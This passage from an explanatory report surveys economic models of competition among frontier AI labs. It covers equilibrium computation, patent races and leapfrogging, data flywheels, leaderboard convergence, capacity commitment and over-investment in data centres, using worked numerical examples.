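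### No equilibrium, or several

Some versions of the model have no equilibrium in which identical firms follow the same strategy and every decision is certain. Suppose two equally good labs must decide whether to stay in a market, and staying costs 4. A lab that stays alone expects future profits of 10, and if both stay, each expects 2. Each lab therefore prefers to leave if the other stays and to stay if the other leaves. The only symmetric equilibrium is for each to stay with probability 0.75, because staying is then worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 − 4 = 0, the same as leaving. There is then a 1 in 16 chance that both leave and the market is empty.

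Random decisions like these are hard to compute in a large model. In *Computable Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, Doraszelski and Satterthwaite show that Ericson and Pakes were wrong to think their model never needs them. To avoid them, Doraszelski and Satterthwaite give each firm a random scrap value that only it knows. A firm then leaves if its scrap value is above a cutoff, and its rivals can only estimate the chance that it will. Their model treats entry costs the same way and always has an equilibrium. Private scrap values also seem reasonable for AI, since a lab may not know what a buyer has offered for a struggling competitor.

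The opposite problem, having too many equilibria, is harder to fix. Return to the two tied labs without exit, and suppose that a government charges 3 for every attempt at a breakthrough, which raises the cost of investing from 1 to 4. There are now two symmetric equilibria without randomisation:

- Neither lab invests, and each is worth 40. A lab that invests once while its rival is idle expects 39.6, so it doesn't.
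- Both labs invest, and each is worth 26.0. A lab that skips one investment expects 24.5, so it keeps investing.

Each outcome sustains itself because the labs' expectations affect what a tie is worth. A tie is worth 40 if the rival is expected to stay idle, so becoming the leader adds only 20, but it is worth 26 if the rival is expected to invest, so becoming the leader adds 34. Both equilibria exist for any cost between 3.6 and about 6.

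The charge could therefore end the race and make both labs better off than the 33.7 they had before, or it could leave them racing and poorer. The model can't predict which, because the computed equilibrium depends on the starting guess. Starting from a guess that rivals stay idle and a tie is worth 40, the computation finds the first equilibrium. Starting from a guess that they invest and a tie is worth 30, it finds the second. Economists have also found multiple equilibria in much larger versions of the framework, and Abbring and colleagues note that little is known about the full set. An analyst who reports how one equilibrium responds to a policy may therefore be leaving out a very different response in another.

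### Too many states

The number of states grows extremely fast as firms and levels are added. If each firm has K possible levels and it doesn't matter which firm is which, an industry of n firms has (K + n − 1)!/[n!(K − 1)!] states. The table shows this number for labs with 40 levels of capability, and for labs that also have 40 levels of capacity and therefore 1,600 possible positions each.

| Labs | Capability only | Capability and capacity |
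|---|---|---|
| **2** | 820 | 1.3 million |
| **3** | 11,480 | 684 million |
| **5** | 1.1 million | 88 trillion |
| **8** | 314 million | about a billion trillion |

A model of three labs with one variable each would therefore run on a laptop, but with this method a model of five labs that choose both research and capacity would not. In each state, the algorithm must also average over rivals' possible next moves, and the number of combinations grows with every additional firm. Pakes concedes in *Methodological Issues in Analyzing Market Dynamics* that adding important features of real industries made the framework complicated enough to hold back empirical work. Economists have still estimated versions for industries such as microprocessors and hard drives.

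One way to keep the problem small is to track only the gap between two labs. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft about labs that compete for computing power, does this in a Markov-perfect model. The model has no entry or exit, and its numbers aren't fitted to data.

Another approach is to compute only the states that the industry visits. Pakes and McGuire's 2001 algorithm simulates the industry one period at a time, updating its estimates only for the current state. It replaces the long calculation of expected values with an average of past simulated outcomes. The method is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error.

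Pakes and McGuire tested the new method on markets of increasing size. As the number of customers doubled, the average number of active firms rose from 3.4 to 6.6. The largest market had about 32 million possible states, but the simulation visited only 117,500 of them, about 0.4 percent, in its last million steps. Larger markets had more states with many firms, but states with only a few firms stopped occurring. In the smallest market, where they could compare the two methods, the new one gave almost the same values and investment rules as the old.

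However, the estimates are poor for states the simulation rarely reaches. This matters little for predicting an industry's usual behaviour, but it would matter more for a question about an unusual state, such as what the other AI labs would do if one suddenly got far ahead. Pakes and McGuire suggest running further calculations around any rare state an analyst cares about.

### Ignoring individual rivals

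A more radical simplification is possible when there are many firms. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, calculate that storing the strategies for 20 firms with 40 levels each would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory. They propose an *oblivious equilibrium*, in which each firm knows its own level and the industry's long-run average state but ignores what its rivals are currently doing. The amount of computation then depends on the number of levels, not the number of firms, so a computer can solve a model of an industry with thousands of firms.

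The approximation relies on firms' good and bad luck roughly cancelling out in a large industry. Weintraub and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate as the market grows, provided that very large firms don't account for too much of the industry. If one firm dominates, as Microsoft did in software, a firm that ignores it will make poor decisions, even if the industry has many firms. The proof also assumes that no shocks hit all firms at once.

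How well the approximation works depends on how strongly firms affect one another. In one example it works even when the four largest firms have nearly the whole market, but in another it fails until there are more than a thousand firms. It looks poorly suited to frontier AI, because an oblivious lab at level 7 would invest the same amount whether its main rival was at level 7 or level 12, and it wouldn't respond if that rival stopped. The approximation therefore removes both preemption and the kind of restraint that *Racing to Ruin* describes.

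*Mean-field equilibrium* takes the same idea to its limit by assuming so many agents that no single one affects the total. Each agent treats the distribution of all the others as fixed, and in equilibrium their decisions reproduce that distribution. This too can be hard to compute. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2026) gives an example with two positions, in which the chance of moving to the first equals the share of agents currently in the second. If 70 percent start in the first position, simple iteration alternates between 30 and 70 percent forever and never reaches the equilibrium of 50 percent.

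Light's solution applies when agents affect one another only through a few totals or averages, such as the industry's total output. When there is only one such quantity, his algorithm picks a trial value, computes how firms would respond, and calculates the value their responses would produce. It then discards the half of the range it no longer needs to search and repeats the process. He proves that this reaches an approximate equilibrium even where simple iteration cycles without converging. The method would suit the thousands of businesses that build products on AI models better than the few labs that supply those models.

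### Two firms and a single answer

Abbring and colleagues keep the rivalry between individual firms but simplify other parts of the model. In their two-firm model, technology improves at random and never gets worse, and firms decide only whether to enter and whether to stay. They also consider only equilibria in which a firm with better technology never leaves while one with worse technology stays. With these restrictions and positive entry costs, there is essentially one equilibrium, and their algorithm always finds it.

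The algorithm solves the possible markets in a particular order. With two levels of technology, it starts with a market in which two firms both have the better one. If both can make a profit together, both stay, and neither can improve further. If only one could make a profit, each randomises between staying and leaving and expects zero, as in the example of the two labs. If even a single firm would lose money, both leave and get zero. In each case, the economist can calculate the pair's value without knowing anything about other kinds of market.

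The algorithm then computes the value of a weaker firm facing a stronger one. The stronger firm will stay whenever the weaker one does, so the weaker firm's value depends only on its own prospects and the result of the first step. The remaining steps cover a strong firm that is alone or has a weaker rival, then two weak firms, and finally a weak firm alone. At each step, repeated updating must converge to a single answer. Computing one equilibrium of an example with 30 levels of technology and 240 market sizes took an average of 10.2 seconds on one core of a current processor.

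The method fails when there is a third firm. A strong incumbent may then prefer a strong rival, because the two together can deter two weaker firms from entering. The algorithm's first step assumes that a firm is never better off with an additional rival, so the algorithm can no longer start. For AI, the lack of investment in the model is a greater limitation, since the main decision in a race is how fast to develop. Abbring and colleagues suggest that their model suits industries where the main choice is whether to continue a fixed development programme, as in pharmaceuticals. They also suggest using its solution as a starting point for tracing the equilibria of richer models.

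Solving the model quickly and reliably makes it practical to compare policies. The paper's main example shows why a policy that works in a simpler model can fail in a dynamic one. The example is a new and growing market with two firms whose costs fall as they gain experience. The paper measures the benefit to society as a constant monthly payment, in units of a typical firm's monthly cost of staying in business. A planner who controlled both firms could achieve 0.150, while an unregulated market achieves 0.080.

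Suppose a regulator in a hypothetical market sets efficient prices and pays each firm what its presence adds to that month's benefit. This policy would be ideal if firms entered once and then only produced. In the dynamic model, it lowers the benefit to 0.061 because the payments don't account for how one firm's presence affects the other's later decisions to enter or leave. Adding a fixed entry fee of 19 raises the benefit to 0.148, almost as much as the planner achieves.

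## Does the leader pull away, or do rivals catch up?

In the examples solved so far, what happens to a lead is set by assumption. In the example with two tied labs, the first breakthrough makes one the leader permanently. In Abbring and colleagues' model, technology improves at random, regardless of what the firms do. If firms can choose how hard to work after one moves ahead, the lead can grow or shrink, depending on who has more to gain from the next step, how much the leader learns from being ahead, and how easily rivals can copy the leader.

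### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole ask how large a lead must be to drive out a rival. In their model, two firms build up experience towards a patent, and each watches the other's progress. If the leader can match any increase in the follower's research effort, the follower drops out however small the lead, because it would pay for research and still lose. The leader can then slow to the pace a monopolist would choose. The follower has a reason to stay only if it can overtake the leader, either because the leader notices its progress too late or because a single discovery can put it ahead.

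Harris and Vickers reach a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where progress is certain and a firm that is far enough ahead makes its rival give up. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they make progress random, so a follower always has some chance of winning. The leader still works harder than the follower, and the race is most intense when the two are close.

An example with invented numbers shows how discouragement works. The first of two labs to make two breakthroughs wins 100. In each round, one lab makes a breakthrough, with equal chances for both, and each lab spends 20. If the labs have one breakthrough each, the final round is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each of them. A lab that trails by one breakthrough to none must win the next round to draw level, so staying in is worth 0.5 × 30 − 20 = −5, and it quits. If a round cost only 10, staying in would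 be worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10, and the race would go on.

The chance to leapfrog can keep the follower in the race even at the higher cost. Suppose one in five of its breakthroughs is a new approach that wins outright. Staying is then worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30) − 20 = 2, slightly better than dropping out.

Frontier AI differs from a patent race because a lab with the second-best model still has customers. A trailing lab therefore has less reason to quit, unless it expects a final prize, such as AGI, that only one lab can win.

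### Who has more to gain from the next step

When there is no final prize, it helps to compare what each lab would gain or lose if the follower caught up. In the earlier example, a leader earned 6 per period, a follower earned 1, and two level labs earned 4 each. If the follower catches up, it gains 3 and the leader loses 2, so the follower has the stronger reason to invest. But if level labs undercut each other until each earns only 2, the follower gains 1 by catching up and the leader loses 4. The leader now has more at stake, so it tends to invest more and extend its lead, a pattern economists call *increasing dominance*.

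The leader generally has more at stake than the follower when the two together earn more than two evenly matched firms would. This is more likely when evenly matched firms compete fiercely on price.

Fierce competition also gives level firms a strong reason to get ahead. In the example, the gain from pulling ahead rises from 2 to 4 when level labs start undercutting each other. Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001) build a model of economic growth around this incentive in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. In their model, a follower must draw level, through its own research or by copying, before it can take the lead. Competition spurs level firms to innovate, but it can discourage followers because catching up leads to a price war. Imitation can increase innovation by bringing firms back level, where they innovate most. But if copying is too easy, firms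 gain little from leading and innovate less.

Copying may also narrow the gap without closing it. Suppose the leader's research adds six months to its lead each year, while the follower removes 30 percent of the lead each year by copying. The lead settles at 20 months, because 30 percent of 20 months is six months. If copying removes 60 percent a year, the lead settles at 10 months, and the follower still never overtakes the leader by copying alone.

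### Learning from sales and from users

A leader may also improve because it sells more. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Cabral and Riordan study two firms whose costs fall with every sale. Each sale is worth more than its immediate profit because it lowers the seller's future costs and denies the rival the same experience, so both firms may cut prices to win it. Cabral and Riordan find conditions under which the more experienced firm is more likely to make the next sale, so its cost advantage tends to grow.

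This force weakens as the leader has less left to learn. If costs fall from 10 to a floor of 6 over a firm's first four sales, a leader with four sales has a cost advantage of 4 over a newcomer. The leader's costs can't fall further, so each of the newcomer's first four sales narrows the gap.

Hagiu and Wright study the same question for data in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). They separate learning across users, where data from some customers improves the product for all, from learning within a user, where the product gets better for a customer who keeps using it. A lab that trains on many people's corrected code would be learning across users, and an assistant that remembers a client's files would be learning within a user. Learning within a user makes customers reluctant to leave, even if a rival's model is just as capable.

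The advantage a lab gets from data depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a lab learns almost as much from its ten-millionth conversation as from its first, the lab with more users keeps pulling away. If returns diminish sharply, a small lab learns more from each new conversation than a large one does, and the gap can close.

### A leader and a follower economy

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts several of these feedbacks into one model for RAND, an American research organisation. The players are two economies, or blocs of countries, and AI can do any work that people can. The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower, each measured in logarithms, so that a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10 percent:

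- **Technology:** this gap grows when the leader uses AI more widely, because use brings lessons and data. Left to itself, it shrinks as knowledge spreads, or grows if better AI speeds up AI research.
- **Deployment:** this gap grows with the technology gap, because better systems are worth using more widely. It shrinks as the follower adopts AI too, and a shortage of hardware holds it back.
- **Hardware:** this gap grows with the difference in income, because the richer bloc can buy more chips and data centres. It shrinks as the follower builds its own.

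The leader also has a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages widen all three gaps. After these advantages fade, competition follows one of four regimes, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The lead grows if technology and deployment strengthen each other faster than both leads fade | The lead grows if income buys hardware, and hardware improves technology, faster than those leads fade |
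| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The condition is the same, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware and technology form the same loop, with slow-moving capital as an extra link |

When both leads would fade if left alone, the condition in the top left corner is that the leads grow if β × ρ is greater than the product of the two rates at which they fade. Here β is the strength of deployment's effect on technology, and ρ is the strength of technology's effect on deployment. If each lead fades by 20 percent a year, the product of the two rates is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, β × ρ is 0.01 and the leads shrink. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the leads eventually grow by about 10 percent a year.

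When hardware is scarce, the leader's income can still keep its rival from catching up. With values near the middle of Sytsma's ranges (a technology lead that fades by 15 percent a year, a hardware lead that fades by 23.5 percent, and β at 0.5), raising the effect of income on hardware from 0.05 to 0.06 is enough to switch the model from convergence to divergence. But the divergence at 0.06 is very slow, with the gaps growing by about 1 percent a year and taking some 60 years to double.

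Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 20 percent of them. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the blocs converged. In the remaining runs, the blocs were formally diverging, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

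These shares aren't probabilities for the real world, because they depend on the range chosen for one coefficient, technology's effect on itself. Its value was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value makes the blocs diverge, so about five runs in eight diverge because of that choice alone. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive value. Of the roughly 1,500 runs expected to have a negative value, only 82, about 5 percent, reached that gap.

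The cause of the divergence also affects whether later action can stop it. Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and, once the leader was five times as rich, imposed restrictions that weakened its learning from deployment, its reinvestment in hardware and its technological progress. At medium strength, these restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but only 6.2 percent with it.

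The model is dynamic, but it isn't a game because neither bloc chooses a strategy. The follower can't respond to falling behind by giving up, working harder or trying to leapfrog the leader. Competition between two labs would also differ from competition between two blocs. A trailing lab can raise money from investors or rent computing power, so its hardware depends less on its income. Staff and ideas may move more easily between labs in one country than between rival blocs, so a technology lead might fade faster.

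### When AI speeds up AI research

The positive values in Sytsma's range represent AI that helps to build better AI. No historical technology provides an estimate, so he derives the upper limit from work by Eth and Davidson (2025) on automating AI research. They estimate that current progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a log growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Full automation of research might multiply that pace by three to six. Sytsma takes a factor of four and assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up becomes a lasting advantage over the follower. The result is 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

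The model misapplies this number. The calculation shows how much faster the leader would advance, which adds a fixed amount to the gap each year. The model instead multiplies the number by the existing gap, so a larger lead produces a larger addition. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Compared with the calculation, the model understates the leader's advantage for smaller leads and overstates it for larger ones.

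The overstatement can become enormous. With a coefficient of 0.25, and ignoring the other feedbacks, a 10 percent lead becomes a threefold lead after ten years and a more than millionfold lead after twenty. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a large but finite size.

AI's effect on the gap between labs depends on whose research it speeds up. If a follower can buy access to the leader's best model, both may advance faster without the gap changing much. AI favours the leader when the leader keeps a better model for its own researchers or has more computing power to run it. It could even favour the follower if it makes reproducing a known result easier than discovering a new one. Measuring how much AI speeds up research at one lab therefore can't show whether that lab's lead will grow, because that depends on how the speedup differs between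 labs.

### Is tipping proved or assumed?

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model competing firms instead of economies. Each provider has a stock of "digital intelligence capital", the general capability of its model, and uses computing power and data to produce more. Customers choose a provider based on capability, price and personal preference. Four equal providers would each have 25 percent of the market. Under the paper's calibration, if one became 10 percent more capable and prices stayed equal, its share would rise to about 30 percent.

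A provider's capital loses value when its rivals improve, even if its own model is unchanged. Zhang and Zhang first assume this and later present it as derived from customers' choices, but the derivation holds only for a firm with less than half the market. Above one half, their formula implies that an extra unit of the leader's capability becomes worth more when a rival improves. This resembles the incentive to escape competition, and it could lead a dominant firm to invest more when a challenger approaches.

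A provider that stops improving loses ground to the others, which the paper calls the Red Queen effect. The size of the loss is less certain. If technology advances by 10 percent a year, the paper's formula and calibration imply that an idle leader's capital loses about 37 percent of its value a year, while the simulation gives 23 percent. The paper presents the simulated figure as a close match with the theory because it uses a smaller coefficient for that comparison.

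The model's route to monopoly is a data flywheel: a better model attracts more use, which produces data that improves the model. Zhang and Zhang state a proposition that a market of equal firms becomes unstable, and ends in monopoly, if firms gain data from use quickly enough compared with how fast the data goes stale. Their condition is

[ηQ/(μD)] × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Here η is the useful data gained from each unit of use, Q is use, μ is the rate at which data goes stale, D is the stock of data, and N is the number of providers. The parameter θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, γ(1 − α) measures how much extra data improves a model, and δ₂ is an extra loss of value for providers that are behind.

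The proof covers only a market where the firms are almost equal. It addresses whether a tiny lead would grow, taking investment in computing power as given. It doesn't show whether that lead would end in monopoly, or that rivals would want to keep investing at the same rate as they fell behind. This part of the analysis leaves out followers who become discouraged and leaders who defend their position.

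Even the narrower claim has gaps. In the proof's steady state, the stock of data D equals ηQ/μ, so the first factor in the condition is always 1 and the speed of the flywheel cancels out. With the paper's calibration, the left side of the condition is about 1.6 and the right side is 0.6, so a market of equal firms should be unstable however slow the flywheel is.

The role of δ₂ is also inconsistent. In the proof, δ₂ is used to restore equality, but it represents an additional loss for firms that are already behind, which should push them further back. The simulations support the view that it pushes them back, because when Zhang and Zhang remove this penalty, the market stays balanced even with the data flywheel running.

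Monopoly appears only in the simulations, where one of four providers starts with 10 percent more data than the others. If the ratio of η to μ is below about 1.5, that provider's advantage fades and the market returns to four equal shares. Above that, it ends up with almost the entire market. The tipping result comes from simulation rather than being simply assumed or proved, and the paper's algebra doesn't explain the threshold.

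Another simulation suggests that a lasting difference between firms may matter more than a head start. With the flywheel below the threshold, providers that begin with very different amounts of capital converge. But when one provider permanently raises its investment intensity by 50 percent, it takes nearly the whole market within five years. This simulation assumes that its three rivals never change their investment plans in response.

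### What the leaderboards show

So far, rivals seem to be catching up, at least among models that the public can use. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena, a website that rates models by having people choose between the answers of two models. Under the standard rating formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons, and a model rated 50 points above should win about 57 percent.

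Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. An increase in the number of ranked models can explain some of this, because tenth place among 400 models is a higher standing than tenth place among 100. One developer can also hold several places with similar models. Raman and colleagues therefore counted developers too, and found that the number within 100 points of the leader had grown 2.4-fold.

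They also found that developers tended to improve more in categories where they were further behind. Among the 12 developers with enough releases, those trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category, such as coding or mathematics, improved by 4.8 points more on average at the next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. A new release doesn't necessarily halve the gap, because the rival may improve in the meantime. Some of the apparent catching up could also be noise, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but further checks suggest that noise doesn't explain the whole pattern.

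Raman and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which developers invest to win more comparisons. Gaps disappear if further investment eventually adds almost nothing to capability and if each developer improves in proportion to how far behind it is. They show that competition can produce such improvement if a trailing developer's capacity to improve stays large enough relative to its gap. The result depends heavily on this condition, which would fail if a lab had fallen behind because it lacked a scarce input, such as chips. Developers in this model care only about the current period, so they never invest early to discourage a rival.

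The shrinking gaps count against the view that a lead in AI already reinforces itself strongly, but they don't rule it out. The ratings cover released models, and a lab could have a better one that it uses only for its own research. Votes may also understate the differences between very capable models if most users' questions are too easy to reveal them. A smaller gap also doesn't show how often the leader changes. The OECD's finding on how briefly developers stay at the frontier is a closer measure of turnover, but that frontier reflects price as well as capability.

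### Why close rivals can earn very different profits

The same small lead in capability can earn a provider a little or a lot more profit, depending on how strongly customers respond to capability, which θ measures. The table applies Zhang and Zhang's demand and pricing formulas to four providers, one of them 10 percent more capable than the other three. It leaves out research spending and capacity limits. The lower value of θ comes from the paper, and the higher one is invented.

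| | Leader's market share | Each rival's market share | Leader's profit compared with a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **θ = 2.5** | 28% | 24% | 1.2 times |
| **θ = 10** | 38% | 21% | 2.3 times |

Customers with tasks at the edge of what models can do might behave as in the second row, since a slightly weaker model may fail completely. For routine work, many models may be good enough, and price or convenience then matters more than a few points on a leaderboard.

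Models with similar overall ratings may also suit different customers. After adjusting the ratings for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category showed a relative strength or weakness that lasted through every quarter. Models from Google and Meta, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics. A lab that is best at something businesses will pay for may earn more than a rival with the same average rating. Specialisation can also reduce price competition, because customers no longer regard the models as interchangeable.

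Usage data gives only a rough idea of who benefits. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, records how many tokens (small pieces of text) each model processes. Between January 2025 and August 2026, usage there became less concentrated, equivalent to a 2.7-fold increase in the number of equally popular AI developers. But tokens from cheap and expensive models count equally, so a developer can have a large share of usage and little revenue. OpenRouter also carries only part of all AI traffic.

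Even a lab with high revenue must spend money to stay close to the frontier. In one simulation by Zhang and Zhang, providers facing a faster-moving leader would have needed to raise research spending to about 1.7 times its earlier level just to hold their market shares. If every lab spends that much to keep up, the gaps between them can stay small while customers receive most of the benefit.

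## Why do rival developers build so much computing capacity?

Labs need computing capacity to train models and to run them for customers. Capacity can also influence rivals, because a lab that has already paid for its data centres can afford to sell cheaply. A competitor that expects this may build less or stay out of the market.

### Capacity as a commitment

In 1977, the economist Michael Spence argued that an established firm could keep newcomers out by holding spare capacity and threatening to use all of it if anyone entered. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the threat works only if the firm would still want to carry it out once a rival had entered.

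Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs sell access to equally good models. The price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. A unit of capacity costs 3 to build and nothing to run. If the labs build without seeing each other's plans, each builds 3 units and makes a profit of 9.

Now suppose lab A builds first and B sees how much A has built before building its own capacity. The more A builds, the lower the price B can expect, so the less B builds. A does best by building 4.5 units, and B responds by building 2.25. A's profit rises to 10.1 and B's falls to 5.1.

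B builds less because A can't recover the money it has spent. If A could return any unit for a full refund, it would keep only about 3.4 units when B has 2.25. B would foresee this, and each lab would again end up with 3 units.

A can sometimes keep B out altogether. Suppose B must also spend 4 on training a competitive model before it can sell anything. If A builds 5 units, B can at best break even, so it stays out and A earns 20. Without a potential rival, A would have built 4.5 units and earned 20.25, so deterring B costs A only 0.25.

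Five units is also the most that A would use if B entered, and B would know that any more would sit idle. If training cost B only 3, A would need about 5.5 units to keep B out, but it could not credibly threaten to use them all.

In *Capital as a Commitment* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled two firms that build capacity gradually while watching each other. A firm with a head start can keep building until its rival's best response is to stop, and then stay larger permanently. They also found equilibria that resemble the agreement to pace, but for capacity. Both firms stop early because each expects that the other would resume building if it kept building itself.

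Building capacity commits a lab less if the capacity has other uses. If lab A could rent its computers to other companies for 3 a unit, serving its own customers would cost it 3 a unit in lost rent. A would be in the same position as if it could recover what it spent on the computers, and B would no longer have a reason to hold back.

A long contract can restore the commitment if the lab must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a $100 billion deal with Amazon that should give it as much as five gigawatts of computing power, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. When chips and power are scarce, such a deal may also leave less for rivals. Dixit's model doesn't include this reason to sign early.

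### When one firm ends up dominant

Capacity lasts in these early models, but AI chips lose value within a few years. *Capacity Dynamics and Endogenous Asymmetries in Firm Size* (Besanko and Doraszelski, 2004) studies what happens when capacity wears out and firms must keep replacing it. The paper uses a Markov-perfect model of two firms, with each firm's capacity as the state.

They find that the outcome depends on how the firms compete and how easily they can reverse an investment. If firms compete in prices and capacity depreciates quickly, the industry moves towards one dominant firm and one small one, even though both have the same costs. Along the way, the firms race to preempt each other, and in the model this race intensifies as investment becomes more reversible. Economists usually expect the opposite, that preemption works best when investment is irreversible, as in the example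 of labs A and B.

A second invented example shows how that can happen. Two labs serve customers who want 10 units a year and will pay up to 5 per unit. The customers buy from the cheaper lab first. A quarter of each lab's capacity wears out every year, and the lab pays replacement costs of 2 a year for each unit of capacity it maintains. The profits below are what the labs earn when each sets its price as a best response to the other's.

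| Capacity of A and B | A's yearly profit | B's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| **5 and 5** | 15 | 15 |
| **8 and 8** | −6 | −6 |
| **8 and 3** | 19 | 7 |

With 8 units each, the labs have far more capacity than customers want, so they undercut each other and lose money. Either lab would gain by shrinking to 3 units, but each would prefer the other to do it, because the one that stays large earns 19. The chance of earning that much can make it worthwhile for a lab to build more than 5 units and hope that its rival shrinks.

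The rival can give way only if its capacity shrinks. If B stops replacing worn-out chips, it falls from 8 units to 3 in between three and four years. If only 5 percent wore out each year, the same decline would take 19 years, and A would have little to gain from forcing it. Fast depreciation therefore means that any commitment lasts less time, but it also makes overbuilding more tempting because the loser's capacity can shrink quickly.

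Firms that compete in quantities have less reason to separate like this. Each decides how much to sell and lets the price adjust, so spare capacity doesn't lead to the same undercutting. AI labs may be closer to this case while computing power is scarce, since a lab that can barely serve its existing customers gains nothing by cutting its price. A glut would move labs closer to competing on price, especially for routine work where customers see several models as interchangeable.

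To study mergers, Chen (2009) extends the model to more than two firms. The paper also cites an older example from the aluminium industry, where producers competing for market share entered an "investment race" to build capacity after 1954.

### How much the firms are spending, and how long it lasts

Most of the money comes from five companies that build data centres for themselves and for the labs. The table shows their total capital spending in billions of dollars, from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

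| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| **Alphabet** | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| **Microsoft** | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| **Meta** | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| **Oracle** | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| **Total** | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. No company has issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter built that column from contracts, leases and other disclosures. The 2026 column is already a little low. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, which would bring the total to about $795 billion.

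At $755 billion, spending in 2026 would equal 2.4 percent of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the companies also build abroad.

Much of this equipment won't last long. Wachter and Wachter assume that servers and AI chips have a useful life of four years, and so lose 25 percent of their value a year, compared with 7 percent for capital in the rest of the economy. Companies assume somewhat longer lives in their accounts. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

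These accounting lives are management estimates. A chip that still works can lose most of its commercial value if newer chips do the same job with less electricity. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so a company with both may keep its position as a builder of data centres long after the chips inside have lost their value.

The assumed life of the chips greatly affects how much an investment in them must earn each year. Wachter and Wachter require AI capital to return 15 percent a year on top of depreciation, so $100 billion of chips with a four-year life must bring in $40 billion a year after running costs. With a six-year life, the chips would have to bring in about $32 billion.

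### A contest for a few dominant positions

In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, published *The AI investment race*, which models the AI boom. In the model, firms invest to win one of a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Every firm's investment advances the technology, but only a handful of firms collect the rewards (The Business Times, *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*). When a firm decides how much to spend, it counts the revenue it may take from rivals as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer.

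Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and it describes this estimate as a conservative baseline. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls.

A contest with invented values, much simpler than the BIS model, shows how such numbers can arise. Four labs spend a total of X on capacity, the industry's revenue is 20√X, and each lab's share of the revenue equals its share of the capacity. The industry's total profit is highest when X is 100, where revenue is 200 and profit is 100.

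The labs will spend more than is best for them as a group. If one lab spends another 1 beyond that level, the industry's revenue rises by about 1, but the lab's own revenue rises by about 1.75, with the extra 0.75 coming from its rivals. Since this is true for every lab, they keep building until total spending, X, is about 306, which is about three times the best level for the group. Revenue is then 350 and profit only 44.

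In this example, doubling capacity raises revenue by 41 percent. If demand were more elastic, so that doubling capacity raised revenue by 74 percent, the labs would build about 2.4 times the best amount rather than three times. If customers instead spent a fixed sum whatever the price, extra capacity would bring the industry no more revenue, and every dollar spent on it would go towards taking customers from other labs.

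The result also depends on what counts as efficient. The example so far counts only the labs' profits, while the BIS benchmark is social efficiency, which also includes gains to customers. Investment is socially efficient when the last dollar invested brings society just enough benefit to cover its cost. If customers value the service at twice what they pay for it, the best total in the example is 400, and labs that build 306 are building too little.

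Society loses from the contest only if much of the spending is wasted, for example on duplicate training runs or on data centres for labs that fail to win a dominant position and can't put them to good use. The argument that developers over-invest therefore rests largely on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market.

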